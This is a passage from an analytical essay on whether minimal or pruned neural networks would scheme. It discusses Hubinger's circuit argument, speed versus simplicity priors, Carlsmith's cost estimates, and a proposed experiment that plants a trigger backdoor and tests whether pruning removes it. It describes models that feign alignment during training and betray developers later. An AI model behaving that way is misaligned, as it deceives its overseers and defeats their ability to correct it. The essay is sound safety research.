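Steps 2 and 3 are assumptions that Hubinger makes plausible but does not prove. A commenter on Hubinger's post questioned step 2, arguing that people use machine learning because they cannot write the solution down directly, whereas the smallest circuit is the best of all possible circuits, whether or not anyone could find it. It could therefore have finished policies built in, along with some gates to recognise the task and pick the right policy. If minimising size removes unnecessary scheming, it should remove unnecessary searching too.

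Hubinger answers that stored policies take up space. Suppose a circuit that can learn any of the tasks needs a million gates, and each finished policy needs 10,000. The learning circuit is then smaller than the stored policies once there are more than 100 tasks. Hubinger also doubts that a stored table would win on speed alone. For example, a step-by-step search is hard to beat for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, because looking something up in a huge table also takes time. The commenter accepts that a table would lose when the range of inputs is unlimited, but still expects good built-in shortcuts to beat general learning.

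Whether step 2 holds therefore depends on the job. A network that only steers a robot arm probably doesn't need to learn anything new while it runs, so step 2 is most likely to hold there. A general agent that meets tasks its developers never listed has much more use for learning, and scheming would also do the most harm in that kind of system.

Another commenter pointed out that the proof does not depend on what deception is, since every step still follows if "deceptive" is replaced with "polite". The proof does not need the circuit to learn, either. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit has that property. The reverse is trivially true, since one task is a set of one. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than the post suggests, but replied that the account of learning makes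 the assumptions believable in the case of deception. The strength of the argument therefore depends mostly on the claims that small circuits will sometimes contain a search and that the search will sometimes go wrong.

### Speed against simplicity

Later discussion has mostly been about priors. Here, a prior is a training method's tendency to favour some programs over others that perform equally well. A simplicity prior favours short programs and a speed prior favours fast ones. The speed prior goes back to *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002). *Loss bounds and time complexity for speed priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter) analyses a variant that can be computed, but only in doubly exponential time, which is far too slow for practical use.

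*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), by an anonymous author, compares three designs that perform equally well in training:

| Design | Code | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: pursues a stored version of the developers' goal | Must store that goal | Shortest |
| Simple schemer: stores only its own simple goal | Shortest | Longest, because it works out what the developers want every time |
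| Fast schemer: stores both goals and checks whether training is over | Longest | Slightly longer than the honest design |

The fast schemer loses to the honest design on both counts. The contest between the honest design and the simple schemer depends on how the training method trades speed against simplicity:

cost = code length + λ × running time

If the honest program has 100 lines and takes 10 seconds, and the schemer has 90 lines and takes 15 seconds, the honest one has the lower combined penalty for length and running time whenever λ is greater than 2. The anonymous author expects the honest design to win for most reasonable values of λ, but calls this a vague intuition. The reasoning is that working out a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates first, while storing it takes few resources.

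Cutting a network's parameters without limiting its computation could favor schemers over honest models, based on the analysis in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022). The paper distinguishes what a model stores in its weights from what it computes as it runs. A schemer needs more computation than an honest model but not more complex weights, because it can work out the developers' wishes from its general knowledge of the world. An honest model has to specify somewhere in its weights that these wishes are its goal, so a limit on parameters would constrain it more.

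Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, doubts that a scheming model would save many parameters by having a simpler goal. If a model with a trillion parameters spends 1 per cent of them on 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or 0.0001 per cent of the model. A schemer would save even less than this, because it needs the same concepts to understand what its developers want and saves only on turning them into a goal. The extra reasoning that scheming requires may also take up parameters.

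To estimate how much computation scheming would take, Carlsmith imagines a model that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it needs ten of them to conclude that it should play along with training, it spends 0.1 per cent of its computation on this, a thousand times the share of parameters it could save. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the pressures on balance work against scheming, but calls the calculation hazy and warns that both effects could be lost in the noise. A model with memory, for instance, might reach the conclusion once and store it instead of working it out for every input. Pruning is noisy too, so a difference of 0.1 per cent would probably not decide which of DarwinLM's candidates survives.

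Network size is also a poor way to limit computation. In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), Colognese considers training a small network and moving to a slightly larger one each time it fails, until one performs well. Colognese calls this "clearly doomed" as a practical method because it requires so much retraining. Restricting size also limits only the maximum computation a network can use on an input. A network just large enough for its hardest inputs has spare capacity on easier ones, which it could use for scheming. Colognese prefers to penalise average computation, for example by training a network to give its answer at an early layer when it can.

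Favouring speed can also lead to programs that fail on new data. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of a program that simulates balls bouncing in a box. If balls collide only with their neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only those pairs for collisions, and it fails once the balls mix. Hubinger also cites evidence that networks do especially badly on new data when they are just large enough to fit their training data. That evidence comes from networks trained at different sizes, so networks pruned from larger ones may not have the same problem. Hubinger concludes that favouring speed would probably make models somewhat safer, though possibly also less competitive.

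More recent work has not settled the question. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that simplicity may favour schemers, because one general goal can produce good behaviour everywhere with few parameters, but that it may equally favour models that simply seek reward. Speed may favour a collection of narrow habits over both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) also holds that all three kinds of model perform about equally well in training, so which one emerges depends on priors such as simplicity and speed.

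### Networks that are not minimal

Christiano's question and Hubinger's argument both concern the smallest possible circuit, which no pruning method or evolutionary search reliably finds. The maze agents kept idle groups of neurons, and DarwinLM stops at a size its user sets. A proof that the smallest circuits never scheme would not apply to these networks. They may have plenty of spare capacity, and Carlsmith estimates that scheming needs very little.

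For the same reason, Hubinger's argument is not evidence that pruned networks deceive anyone. It undermines any guarantee that the smallest network is free of hidden aims, but it does not show how often small networks acquire them in practice.

Pruning might still remove a hidden aim by accident. Any weights that serve only to betray the developers would be inactive on ordinary calibration text, so pruning could easily remove them. Mallen and Shlegeris make a related point about training, which may weaken tendencies that are never used. But a schemer would plan and carry out its betrayal largely with skills that it also needs for ordinary work, and pruning tends to spare those skills.

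Researchers could test whether pruning removes hidden aims by training a network to behave differently when its input contains a rare trigger, pruning it on text without the trigger, and then supplying the trigger. They would also have to check whether brief retraining on unrelated text brings the behaviour back. Even if pruning removed the planted behaviour completely, that would be only weak evidence about aims that arise on their own, which may be much harder to separate from the network's useful skills.
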